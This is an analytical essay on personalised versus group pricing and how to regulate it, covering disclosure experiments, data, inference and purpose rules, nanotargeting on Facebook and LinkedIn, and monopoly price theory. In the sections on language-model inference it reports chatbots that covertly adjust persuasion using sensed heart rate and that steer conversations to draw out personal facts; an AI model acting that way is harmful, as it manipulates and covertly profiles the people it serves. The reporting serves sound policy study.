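Between 6% and 38% of participants in Dublin and between 4% and 15% in Santiago remembered a notice, depending on its wording and how strictly the researchers defined remembering. The notices had no effect on what people bought. When the personalised shop had raised its prices, participants paid 2% more on average than they would have paid for the equivalent item on the other tab, even though switching shops took one click. Yet two-thirds of participants in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought that online personalised pricing should not be allowed.

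A notice that people do remember may still fail to warn them. Van Boom and colleagues asked 426 Dutch students to imagine booking a hotel, and gave most of them one of four notices about prices based on past purchases. At least 80% of each of these groups later recalled the notice correctly. The researchers then measured how strongly the students intended to buy, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Notice | Intention to buy |
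|---|---|
| No notice | 5.14 |
| Your price is higher than other people's | 5.15 |
| Your price is higher or lower than other people's | 5.38 |
| You get an "appropriate" price | 5.63 |
| Your price is lower than other people's | 5.61 |

Students who learned that they were paying more than others were as willing to buy as students who learned nothing. The vague word "appropriate" helped the seller as much as promising a lower price, and in a follow-up with Americans it helped as much as promising that everyone paid the same. The differences are small and the bookings were hypothetical, but letting sellers write their own notices would give them a reason to choose flattering wording. Mentioning software may also help sellers. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes research in which people objected less to prices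 based on traits such as age and gender if they knew that an algorithm had set them, because they felt less judged.

A notice can change people's behaviour when they have to look at it and it explains how to get a better price. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, offered people a $10 Walmart gift card over several rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. One group first had to view a short notice that their decisions might change later prices, and almost all of them understood it. In the second round, they were 20.5 percentage points less likely to buy than people who had seen no notice and had nothing to gain by holding out because it was their last round. People without a notice also learned to hold out when they expected more rounds, but less so.

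Some of Porat's participants turned down a card that was worth more to them than its price, so holding out left them worse off. In a later theoretical article, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, Porat (2026) argues that compulsory disclosure may reduce overall welfare even though it leaves buyers better informed.

Some defenders of individual pricing oppose mandatory disclosure. CCIA's *Why New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that shoppers will take New York's compulsory notice as a warning and distrust good discounts. It also objects that a delivery app would have to show the notice merely for using a customer's address to calculate the cost of a longer trip. The objection about delivery apps is fair, but the claim about distrust fits poorly with the experiments, in which most shoppers either missed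 the notice or were not put off by it.

Disclosure might do more by changing how sellers behave. *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* describes a laboratory market in which sellers avoided charging different prices when everyone could see them. That would protect buyers from paying more than their neighbours, but sellers were also more likely to set prices too high for customers with a low willingness to pay, a drawback Zhang would recognise.

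## The case for regulating data and purpose instead

Suppose an online appliance shop has a million customers and uses a model trained on their purchases, browsing and late payments to identify 40,000 who are probably short of money. Few other shops will let these people pay in instalments, so the shop charges them $540 for a washing machine that everyone else can buy for $480. Because all 40,000 see the same price as a group, a ban on individual targeting would leave the surcharge legal, though it would forbid the shop from singling out one of them for the same surcharge.

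Some critics conclude that the number of people a seller targets is the wrong test. They would restrict the data used to set a price, the traits a seller may infer, or the purpose the price serves.

### Restricting the data

*Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) explains why the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supports the California bill that Consumer Reports co-sponsors. The bill covers both group and individual prices that depend on personal information gathered through electronic surveillance, so it would make the washing-machine surcharge illegal.

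EFF objects mainly to the surveillance. If personal data help sellers set prices, every business has a reason to collect more, and a business with no use for the data can sell them to a broker. Businesses have this incentive whether sellers set prices for one person or for a group of 40,000. For the same reason, EFF wants governments to ban advertising based on people's online behaviour.

Several of EFF's examples are group prices. The Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in some postcodes, and Asian customers were twice as likely as others to be offered the higher price. Tinder charged people aged 30 to 49 more than people aged 18 to 29. Each price depended on one fact that many people share, so a ban on individual targeting would not have stopped either practice.

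But a data rule also blocks useful discounts. If the shop used the same model to offer its 40,000 poorer customers $60 off, it would break the same law. *The Price is Right*, a Future of Privacy Forum report (Spivack, 2026), lists everyday offers that depend on personal data, such as a deal for a customer who has not bought anything recently or has left items in an online basket.

EFF's first answer is that a customer who gets a lower price in exchange for her data has still lost something, because privacy is a human right and should not be traded. It adds that such offers put the most pressure on people with low incomes. A customer who needs a washing machine might reasonably disagree and prefer the $60. EFF's second answer is that the bill exempts discounts that a shop posts openly for broad groups, such as pensioners. The appliance shop could probably post a discount for anyone on unemployment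 benefit, although some people would not notice it and others would rather not tell a shop that they are out of work.

A data rule also needs a definition of the data. EPIC urged Maryland's legislators to reuse the definition of "personal data" already in state law, so that businesses would not have to follow two definitions. Under any definition, the rule cannot cover a price that uses no personal data. The shop could open a branch in a poor district with no competitors and charge every customer $540 without knowing anything about them.

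### Restricting the inference

A rule on inference would let sellers use traits that customers declare, such as being a student, but not traits that a model guesses. None of the shop's 40,000 customers told it that they were short of money, so the shop could not act on its guesses about who was. Customers know what they have told the shop and can correct it, but a customer whom the model wrongly judges to be short of money pays the extra $60 without knowing that there is a judgement to dispute.

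Companies can draw intimate inferences about people from their data. Hedges (2026) told the US Senate that large digital platforms collect data about consumers that include their inferred emotional state. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, note that Facebook may be able to infer sexual orientation and imminent suicide attempts, and that other companies have used Facebook data to decide who can get a loan. In an Oxford Internet Institute announcement, Mittelstadt says that AI increasingly cuts the link between how people behave and how others perceive them.

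Wachter and Mittelstadt think that data-protection law currently fails to protect people from inferences they cannot anticipate or verify. They would not ban all such inferences, but they would require a company to justify a high-risk one by explaining why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. People could then challenge the inference. The appliance shop might be able to show that its model is accurate, but it would struggle to explain why being short of money is an acceptable reason to charge someone more. So this milder rule would probably forbid the surcharge too, but only because its purpose was judged unacceptable.

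One objection is that people constantly draw conclusions about each other from what they see. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", under which someone who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over anything others infer from it. If the principle is right, a customer who lets the shop record her purchases cannot complain that it invades her privacy by working out that she is short of money, but she can still object to paying $60 more as a result.

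A more practical difficulty is that a pricing program doesn't need to label anyone. It estimates each customer's chance of buying at each price, and it could charge the same 40,000 people $540 because their browsing resembles that of earlier customers who paid it. A rule against guessing that people are poor would not cover this. Banning all guesses about customers would cover it, since the estimated chance of buying is itself a guess, but would also forbid most personalised discounts.

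### Groups that a model creates

Data-protection laws mostly protect identifiable people. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) argue that this misses how organisations usually use large data sets, which is to act on types of people. In Floridi's chapter, a company may not care who Alice is, only whether she goes to a certain place of worship or has a certain disease. He calls it a "very dangerous fallacy" to think that protecting data about identifiable individuals will also protect groups. He compares most of us to sardines. Each sardine may believe that the net is meant for it, but the net is there to catch the shoal, so saving the sardine requires protecting the shoal.

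Taylor and colleagues also argue that groups do not exist until someone chooses a property to sort people by. On a bus, someone looking for children who need an adult with them will pick out different passengers from someone looking for pensioners who qualify for a discount. The 40,000 customers became a group only when the shop's model sorted them. They have never met, and Helm points out in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data* that people may not know an algorithm has grouped them. These customers therefore can't protest together the way pensioners can when a shop withdraws their discount.

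Discrimination law may not help them either. According to the summary of a talk by Wachter at an O'Reilly technology conference, European anti-discrimination law will not apply to ad hoc groups whose members don't share a historically protected trait, such as ethnicity or religion. Wachter suggests a right to reasonable inferences as a remedy.

Giving rights to groups like these in advance is hard because there are so many of them. Floridi notes that *n* people can form 2^n groups, counting the empty one, so forty people can form more than a trillion. He proposes starting from the practice that creates the group, as an American class action does. Buyers of certain Electrolux clothes dryers became a group because of an allegation that the dryers could catch fire. The shop's pricing records could identify its 40,000 customers in the same way.

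This establishes who could complain to a court, but the court would still need a way to decide when they should win. Sorting people into a group is not enough, since a shop that offers pensioners a discount does that too. Floridi argues that sorting people is justified only as far as its purpose is, which leaves open which purposes to forbid.

### Exploiting vulnerability

The purpose-based proposal would bar sellers and campaigns from exploiting illness, distress, addiction or protected traits, no matter how many people share them. According to the website Transformative Private Law, many legal scholars want the law to ban online strategies that target consumers' vulnerability, or to treat such strategies as automatically unfair.

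The table shows how each rule would treat three versions of the washing-machine case. In all three, the shop offers thousands of people the same price.

| Rule | Surcharge for people a model judges to be short of money | Surcharge for people who say on a form that they are short of money | Unadvertised discount for people a model judges to be short of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on individual targeting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
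| Data rule, as in the California bill | Forbidden | Unclear: depends on whether a form counts as surveillance | Forbidden |
| Ban on acting on inferred traits | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ban on exploiting distress | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the ban on exploiting distress forbids both surcharges and allows the discount. It could also cover practices that don't change prices. EFF's *San Francisco* (2026) quotes an FTC illustration in which an app profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. A rule about customised prices might miss this because the price of each thermometer stays the same, but a regulator could still ask whether the app is exploiting a worried parent. The same question applies to a casino that sends the same "free spins" message to every customer whose play suggests addiction.

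European Union law on unfair commercial practices covers vulnerability caused by infirmity, age or credulity, but not by lack of money. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, explain that a judge normally considers how a practice would affect an average, reasonably well-informed consumer. If the practice is likely to affect only an identifiable vulnerable group, the judge considers an average member of that group instead.

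Helberger and colleagues think any such list is the wrong approach, because anyone can become vulnerable in the wrong circumstances. They distinguish potential vulnerability from actual vulnerability. For example, all fertile women are potentially vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is actually vulnerable depends on things like her health and her access to care. Likewise, every customer whose habits a company has recorded is potentially vulnerable to manipulation, but the unfairness begins when the company uses what it knows to distort the customer's decisions.

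They also describe "situational monopolies", in which competitors exist but a customer's circumstances keep her from using them. For instance, a car company can charge more for its own insurance if it presents that insurance as the only real choice. The appliance shop is in a similar position with customers who cannot get instalments elsewhere.

However, a rule against exploiting vulnerability has no clear boundary. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) finds that most, if not all, consumers may now experience vulnerability. Helberger and colleagues report that the legal scholar Norbert Reich thinks the law should separate vulnerability from mere weakness, and that another critic, Cole, objects that such a broad concept obscures the needs of specific groups.

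A rule against exploiting vulnerability is hard to apply because vulnerability is hard to define. Regular customers who never look elsewhere will pay more than bargain hunters. If their habit counts as a vulnerability, the rule forbids most personalised price rises. If only financial distress counts, someone has to decide how short of money a person must be, and the shop's model produces only a score. A short list of forbidden grounds, such as illness, bereavement and debt, would be easier to apply, but it would miss someone who spends carelessly after family arguments.

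### Proving the purpose

Even with a clear list, it is still hard to show why a price is high, and lenders are the hardest case. They have a legitimate reason to charge riskier borrowers more, and people in financial distress are often riskier. AI Now Institute's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025) reports that two of the pricing-tool companies the FTC studied market specifically to financial firms, including credit card companies.

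Suppose a lender charges most people 15% on a one-year loan of $1,000, but charges 27%, or $120 more, to a large group that its model classifies as in distress. If 3% of ordinary borrowers and 7% of distressed borrowers default, and the lender loses the whole $1,000 each time, lending to the distressed group costs about $40 more per loan. The lender can charge the other $80 because these borrowers can't borrow elsewhere. A borrower sees only the 27% rate, and a regulator would need the lender's default records to separate the $40 from the $80.

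The California bill would not help these borrowers, because it covers only retailers' prices for goods. Extending it to lenders would make the regulator's job easier, because this surcharge would not qualify for the bill's exemptions for certain discounts and for price differences based "solely" on cost.

*Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) argues that it is close to impossible to monitor perfectly how firms use consumer data, so the practical question is often whether to let firms collect it at all. This favours rules on data over rules on purpose, but it is also a problem for the California bill, which restricts only the use of data in pricing, not its collection. A regulator enforcing the bill would still have to show that personal data affected a price, though not why the seller wanted to charge more.

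Helberger and colleagues would make purpose rules easier to enforce by dropping intent from the test. A regulator would look at how a system is designed and what it does to customers. In the lending case, it could compare the rates that distressed and other borrowers pay after subtracting the cost of defaults. This works well for a large group because the regulator can count the defaults and see whether 7% was right. If the lender sets a separate rate for each borrower, the regulator can check whether the lender's risk estimates are right on average, but it can't tell whether one woman's rate reflected her risk or her desperation.

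## Whether group and individual targeting can be told apart

A ban on individual targeting works only if a regulator can tell whether a system targets groups or individuals. That is easy for a student discount or a campaign letter to one named voter, but much of the software that companies now use falls between these two cases.

### From one price to a price for each person

Mathematically, a pricing system is a function that assigns each customer to a cell based on facts about them, and everyone in a cell gets the same price. A uniform price puts everyone in one cell, and a student discount uses two. Individual targeting puts at most one person in each cell. A seller can go from one cell to millions by adding one fact at a time, without changing the kind of function it uses.

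In *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) describe segments as smaller markets that add up to the whole, as US postcodes add up to the national market. In their model, perfect price discrimination happens when everyone in a segment values the product equally, which doesn't require segments of one person. If 5,000 customers would each pay at most $5 for a box of eggs, a shop that charges all of them $5 leaves none of them any surplus. So a group price can have the effect that people usually associate with individual prices.

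Twenty-three yes-or-no traits have 2^23, or 8,388,608, possible combinations, roughly one for each resident of New York City. If every trait split the city in half, independently of the others, some combinations would by chance belong to no one and others to several people, and about 37% of residents would have a combination that no one else shared. With thirty traits, about 99% would.

Many real traits are rare, and many go together, so the cells are very uneven in size. Many students rent and cycle, for example, but probably few own three houses. Rarity alone has a large effect. Suppose that only one resident in ten has each of the 23 traits. About 740,000 residents would then have none of them and would share a single cell, but a resident with seven of them would probably be alone. The same program would then be targeting the 740,000 as a group and the other resident as an individual.

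### How few interests single out one person

Facebook infers people's interests from their activity and lets advertisers combine those interests to choose an audience. González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, measured how many interests it takes to narrow an audience to one person. They took the interests Facebook had assigned to 2,390 people who had installed their browser extension, and used Facebook's advertising tool to look up how many users shared each combination. Among 1.5 billion users, a person's four rarest interests were enough to single that person out with 90% probability. It took 22 interests if they were picked at random from the person's list.

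Half of the interests in the data belonged to fewer than about 420,000 users, or one in 3,600. If interests were independent, three that rare would usually be enough to single someone out. In practice it takes more, probably because the interests on a typical person's list are more popular than that and people who share one interest often share others.

The tool never reported an audience smaller than 20, so González-Cabañas and colleagues had to extend the trend down to one. They then checked the estimate by running 21 real advertising campaigns aimed at three of themselves. This is how many people each campaign reached:

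| Interests used | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,824 | 89,328 | 39,520 |
| 7 | 2,992 | 1,843 | 2,221 |
| 9 | 743 | 1,152 | 749 |
| 12 | 152 | 201 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine campaigns reached only their target and cost €0.12 in total. Three people are a small sample, and the extension's users were mostly men who had chosen to install it. Still, the table shows how an advertiser can use the same tool to narrow an audience from a crowd to one person by adding interests.

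An advertiser would rarely know 20 of a stranger's Facebook interests, because Facebook doesn't publish them, but LinkedIn users publish their skills. Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, found that a user's location combined with either 13 random skills or their five rarest had a 75% probability of being unique among about 970 million users. LinkedIn had blocked this way of targeting individuals by November 2023.

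### How models fill in missing traits

A seller who lacks a fact about a customer can often estimate it. Kosinski and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, using the Facebook Likes, self-descriptions and psychological test results of more than 58,000 volunteers. They reduced the Likes to a smaller set of patterns and fitted a model linking those patterns to each trait. The model could then estimate a person's traits from Likes alone. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which 85% of the time.

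It did worse on personality, where its estimates had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with test scores, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*. A correlation of 0.40 means that the two share only 16% of their variation. Income matters more to a seller, and predictions of it are about as accurate. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of up to 0.43 between the incomes of 2,623 Americans and predictions based on their Likes and posts. Such estimates are useful to a seller with a million customers, even though they are unreliable for any one customer.

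These methods needed thousands of people with known traits to learn from. Now someone can give a language model a person's writing and ask it to guess their traits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and the model placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. On 520 Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess about traits such as location, income and sex was right up to 85% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal such things and, with no independent record of the traits, scored the guesses against their own reading of the profiles.

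Newer studies use people who reported their own traits, and the results are more mixed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts like their age, gender or religion, and had an open-weights language model guess from the rest. They scored it with F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct guesses and penalises missing members of a group:

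| Trait | Model's score | Score for always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified nearly half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Among 212 Indian participants who also donated their Google and YouTube histories, it scored 0.56 when predicting income from their chats and 0.62 when predicting it from their Google searches. A stronger model might do better.

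Models infer much less from a single conversation. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested Kimi K2.6, a strong model, on 7,481 real conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Results were similarly modest in *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), where a model given the advertisements shown in one browsing session guessed gender correctly 59% of the time and party preference 35% of the time, against 20% by chance.

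Some results look better because the test was easier. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic facts and 74.6% of mental-health facts, but the 240 conversations it used were synthetic. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that inference is considerably harder in realistic conversations. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between personality scores from chats and scores from a standard questionnaire, but the chats were guided and only 33 people took part.

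Models also make up details about people. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model inferred from a user's job as a software engineer that the user's apartment had "a modern and functional design".

Individual targeting is still individual when it relies on wrong guesses. If a shop's model classifies a woman as a man and the shop prices a coat accordingly, the shop has still chosen her price from data about her. But wrong guesses do change who belongs to a group. If a shop used a model as inaccurate as Zaman and Garimella's to offer a discount to women, nearly half of the women would miss out, some men would get it, and only the shop could list the people who qualified.

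### Four systems that are hard to classify

Consider a shop with a million customers, and four systems that it or a campaign might use.

- **A pricing tree.** The program sorts customers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have bought before, and each of 400 end points, or leaves, has its own price. The average leaf holds 2,500 people.
- **A lookalike audience.** An advertiser gives a platform a list of its customers, and the platform finds two million other people whose data resemble theirs. All of them get the same advertisement, but the platform has scored each of them individually.
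- **A neural network.** It takes 200 facts about a customer and returns a price, such as $47.13. It has no named groups.
- **A chatbot.** It adapts what it writes to one person during one conversation and then deletes everything.

Ordinary advertising already resembles the lookalike audience. An advertiser on Facebook can target people interested in swimming, but according to *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022), Facebook's estimate of the ad's relevance to each user significantly affects who receives it.

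A law could define what it permits in at least four ways. It could permit prices and messages that use no personal data, that go to at least 1,000 people, that use only traits people have declared, or that follow a published criterion. The table applies each definition to the four systems and, for comparison, to a student discount.

| System | No personal data | At least 1,000 people | Declared traits only | Published criterion |
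|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student discount | Forbidden unless exempt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pricing tree | Forbidden | Allowed if the shop merges small leaves | Depends on the questions | Allowed if the shop publishes the tree |
| Lookalike audience | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Neural network | Forbidden | Depends on how the regulator counts | Depends on whether behaviour counts as declared | Forbidden |
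| Chatbot | Forbidden on a broad reading | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |

Under the definitions used here, the student discount, the lookalike audience and a tree with large leaves are group targeting, while the network and the chatbot are individual targeting. Only the 1,000-person minimum comes close to sorting them this way, and it is easy to get around.

### Personal data and singling out

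The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. One of its explanatory notes mentions "singling out" as a way of identifying someone. According to an EU advisory body, this doesn't require a name, and a description such as "the man wearing a black suit" can be enough. A common surname can identify someone in a classroom, but not in a whole country.

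Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, turned this into mathematics. They consider any yes-or-no test that a person's record can pass or fail, and say that the test isolates someone if exactly one record in the data set passes. A law can't demand that nobody ever isolate anyone, because people can do it by luck. Take a data set of 365 random Americans and the test "born on 15 March". Without any access to the data, the chance that exactly one person passes is

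*365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%*

The calculation is nearly the same as the one for New Yorkers who are alone in their cells. Cohen and Nissim therefore count a test as singling out only if it isolates someone much more often than chance would for a test that specific. "Born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and plays the piano professionally" would almost never match one of 365 people by chance. Anyone who isolates a person with such tests even 10% of the time must have learned something from the data.

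A similar idea could define a price as individually targeted if the seller's conditions pick out one customer far more reliably than luck would. The Facebook campaigns with 20 interests would meet that definition, and a student discount wouldn't. But the GDPR's definition of personal data is much broader. A shop that checks a student card is using information about an identifiable person, even though thousands of others get the same price. A ban on using personal data would therefore separate tailored prices from uniform ones, and would forbid all group discounts except those that a legislature exempted, as in the California bill.

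The chatbot is the least certain case. It keeps no profile and may never learn a name, but under the EU's broad definition it arguably singles a person out by replying only to them. A narrower definition, limited to names and account numbers, would miss it. Unnamed text can also identify its writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to match pseudonymous online profiles to real people and often succeeded within minutes. The EU's broad definition will probably last for now. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced member states' position for negotiations on simplifying EU data law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they agreed to keep the existing definition.

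A firm could formally comply with a ban by deleting names and calling the data anonymous, although Zaman and Garimella found that a model can still infer much from the remaining data. It could also run the pricing network on the customer's own phone, receive only the resulting price, and argue that it never held her data.

Privacy techniques could make individual targeting look more respectable. Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published results barely depend on any one person's record, prevents singling out. The shop could truthfully advertise that it had trained its pricing network with differential privacy. That would protect the past customers whose records trained the network, but the network would still use 200 facts about the next customer to set a price for her.

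### A minimum number of people

A rule could require at least 1,000 people to get each price, but the regulator would have to decide whom to count. If it counts everyone who pays the same price, the shop can comply by rounding the neural network's prices. Between $40 and $60 there are 2,001 prices in whole cents, so a million customers would average about 500 per price. If the shop rounds to the nearest ten cents, there are 201 prices and an average of about 5,000 customers for each. The network would still use 200 facts about each customer.

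The regulator could instead count the people who share all the data that produced the price. Hardly any two customers match on all 200 facts, so the network would fail this test. The shop could respond by training a pricing tree to imitate the network, with every leaf large enough to be legal. With a million customers, the tree could have up to 1,000 such leaves. Its prices might not differ much from the network's, in which case customers would gain little from the switch.

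Cohen and Nissim give a reason to distrust minimum group sizes in general. Some organisations publish data in k-anonymous form, meaning that each person shares a description with at least k − 1 others. But the software that does this keeps the descriptions as detailed as it can, so that the data stay useful. If ten people share a very detailed description, adding a condition that a tenth of people meet will single out exactly one of them about 39% of the time. Cohen and Nissim therefore disagree with the EU advisory body, which concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

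They also prove that a collection of statistics can isolate someone even if each is harmless by itself. Discounts can combine in the same way. Suppose the shop issues ten coupons worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 cents, and sends each to about half a million customers. By choosing who gets which coupons, it can give any customer any discount from nothing to $10.23. A regulator who checked the coupons one at a time would find ten large groups, so the minimum group size would have to apply to the final price after all discounts. Even then, the shop could pad a small segment with people who had closed their accounts and would never see the price.

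For messages, a minimum would help with secret campaign promises, because a leaked copy would show what many people received. The lookalike audience passes easily, since two million people see the same advertisement. A chatbot can't pass, even one that only explains how to return a kettle, because no two conversations are the same. A legislature would therefore have to exempt ordinary customer service. A campaign could also get around the rule by sending 50,000 voters an identical letter with a link to a chatbot, which would then tailor its persuasion to each voter.

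### Declared and inferred traits

Under a rule that permits only declared traits, the size of a group doesn't matter. A shop whose sign-up form had 23 yes-or-no questions could legally set a separate price for nearly every combination of answers, and many customers would have a combination that no one else had. The lookalike audience would be illegal despite its two million members, because none of them declared that they resemble the advertiser's customers.

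Much of the data in a pricing tree or a neural network is recorded behaviour, such as a customer looking at the returns page twice, which she hasn't declared and the shop hasn't inferred. If a law treats this behaviour as declared, the network can use all of it, but if the law treats it as inferred, the shop can't give regular customers a tenth purchase free.

Conversations raise the same problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to real chat histories to see how the earlier conversation changed a model's answers. The recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 between two conversations, but where demographic groups differed significantly, the largest gap in average recommendations was about $571. The topic of the earlier chat mattered more than the user's demographic group. With one model, people who had discussed luxury travel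 got higher recommendations, and people who had discussed looking for a job got lower ones. A chatbot can therefore treat people very differently without inferring a trait that a law could forbid it to use.

Groups can still end up with different advice, since younger people talk about job searches more often. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base advice on any user characteristics, but this worked only for political questions.

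Some systems respond to signals that people cannot easily control. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had a chatbot argue with 24 people who wore virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the headset passed the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size, and the chatbot adjusted its tone without mentioning this. Participants who didn't yet know about the sensing rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had the signals. A racing pulse is temporary and not something a person declares, so a rule about traits might not cover it, though a rule about personal data probably would.

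The simplest way to comply in form only with a ban on individual targeting is to ask customers about themselves. A shop's chatbot could ask a customer whether she is buying a gift and when she needs it. If she answers "tonight", she has told the shop she is in a hurry, and it can charge her more. Staab and colleagues simulated chatbots that steered friendly conversations to draw out personal facts, and found that 2023 models could already do this.

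### A published criterion

A rule could instead require sellers to publish how they set prices, in enough detail that customers can work out their own price and anyone else's. Group size wouldn't matter under this rule either. The dollar-off-per-purchase scheme described earlier bases each customer's price on their own record, but it would be legal because anyone can check it. This rule fits the argument that shoppers need prices they can compare.

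The pricing tree could pass fairly easily. If it is balanced, nine yes-or-no questions are enough to reach any of its 400 leaves, because they allow 512 combinations of answers. A customer could answer them on the shop's website, then change an answer to see what a neighbour would pay. The shop might prefer a simpler tree once customers could see that, for instance, people who had recently moved house paid $6 more.

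The neural network would fail because, even if the shop published it and a researcher could run it, an ordinary customer doesn't know which 200 facts the shop holds about her. The lookalike audience would fail for a similar reason, as nobody can check a description like "people who resemble our customers". A chatbot's prices could pass if it quoted them from a published list, but its messages couldn't, because nobody can state in advance what it will write to each person. A campaign would therefore need a different rule, such as an obligation to archive its chatbot's conversations.

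A firm could comply with this rule and still target individuals in several ways. It could publish a criterion that only one customer meets, such as having bought a blue kettle at the Leeds branch on 3 March. A minimum group size would prevent this, and seems most useful here. The firm could also set a high public price that almost nobody pays and send customers private discounts. To stop this, the rule would have to cover discounts as well as list prices.

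It could also publish a criterion that customers can't verify, such as "members with an engagement score above 70". The rule would be public, but the score would come from the same 200 facts and the same kind of model, and a customer with a score of 69 couldn't check whether it was right.

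## What price theory says about splitting customers more finely

If a shop can replace individual prices with a legal pricing tree that charges nearly the same amounts, the important question is whether fine pricing harms buyers. Economic theory gives no general answer. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that welfare generally shifts from consumers to suppliers as prices become more personal, because a seller can charge closer to the most each buyer would pay when the groups are smaller and more alike. That is a fair rule of thumb for a seller without rivals, but even a monopolist's customers can be better off when they are divided more finely.

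### Ninety shoppers and one shop

Suppose a shop with no competitors sells something that costs it nothing to supply. Each of its 90 customers wants one unit. Thirty would pay at most $1, thirty at most $2 and thirty at most $3. If the shop charges everyone $1, it earns $90. At $2 it sells 60 units and earns $120, and at $3 it sells 30 and earns $90. So its most profitable uniform price is $2. At that price, the $3 shoppers each pay $1 less than they were willing to, for a total consumer surplus of $30, and the $1 shoppers buy nothing.

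The table compares this with three ways of dividing the same 90 people:

| Groups | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $2 | $120 | $30 |
| Three groups of 30, one for each value | $1, $2 and $3 | $180 | $0 |
| 60 shoppers (30 at $1, 10 at $2, 20 at $3) and 30 shoppers (20 at $2, 10 at $3) | $1 and $2 | $120 | $60 |
| The $1 and $2 shoppers together, the $3 shoppers apart | $2 and $3 | $150 | $0 |

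The second row is perfect personalised pricing, in which everyone pays exactly their limit, and it takes only three groups of 30.

In the third row, the shop earns $60 from the larger group whether it charges $1, $2 or $3. If it charges $1, everyone in that group buys, and together they keep $50. The other group pays $2 and keeps $10. All 90 shoppers now get the good, nobody pays more than the old price, and the shop earns what it did before.

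The division in the fourth row looks more like an ordinary discount scheme, because it separates the $3 shoppers from everyone else. The shop earns $60 from the $1 and $2 shoppers whether it charges them $1 or $2. If it charges them $2, the $1 shoppers still go without, the $3 shoppers pay a dollar more than before, and buyers keep nothing. If it charges them $1, buyers keep $30.

These results don't depend on which price the shop picks when two are equally profitable. In the third row, moving one $3 shopper from the larger group to the smaller makes $1 strictly the best price for the larger group, and the totals become $121 in profit and $59 in consumer surplus. In the fourth row, removing one $1 shopper makes $2 strictly the best price for the first group.

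More data can therefore help buyers and then hurt them. If the shop starts with one group, learns enough to form the two groups in the third row, and then learns everyone's exact value, consumer surplus rises from $30 to $60 and then falls to zero.

### The surplus triangle

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out everything that can happen when a monopolist divides its customers. Three limits are easy to see. Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody pays more than their limit. Profit can't fall below the uniform-price profit, because the shop could always ignore the groups and charge everyone $2. And the two together can't exceed what the good is worth to all the buyers, which is $180 here. Their theorem is that every combination within these limits is possible:

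*consumer surplus ≥ 0; profit ≥ uniform-price profit; consumer surplus + profit ≤ total value*

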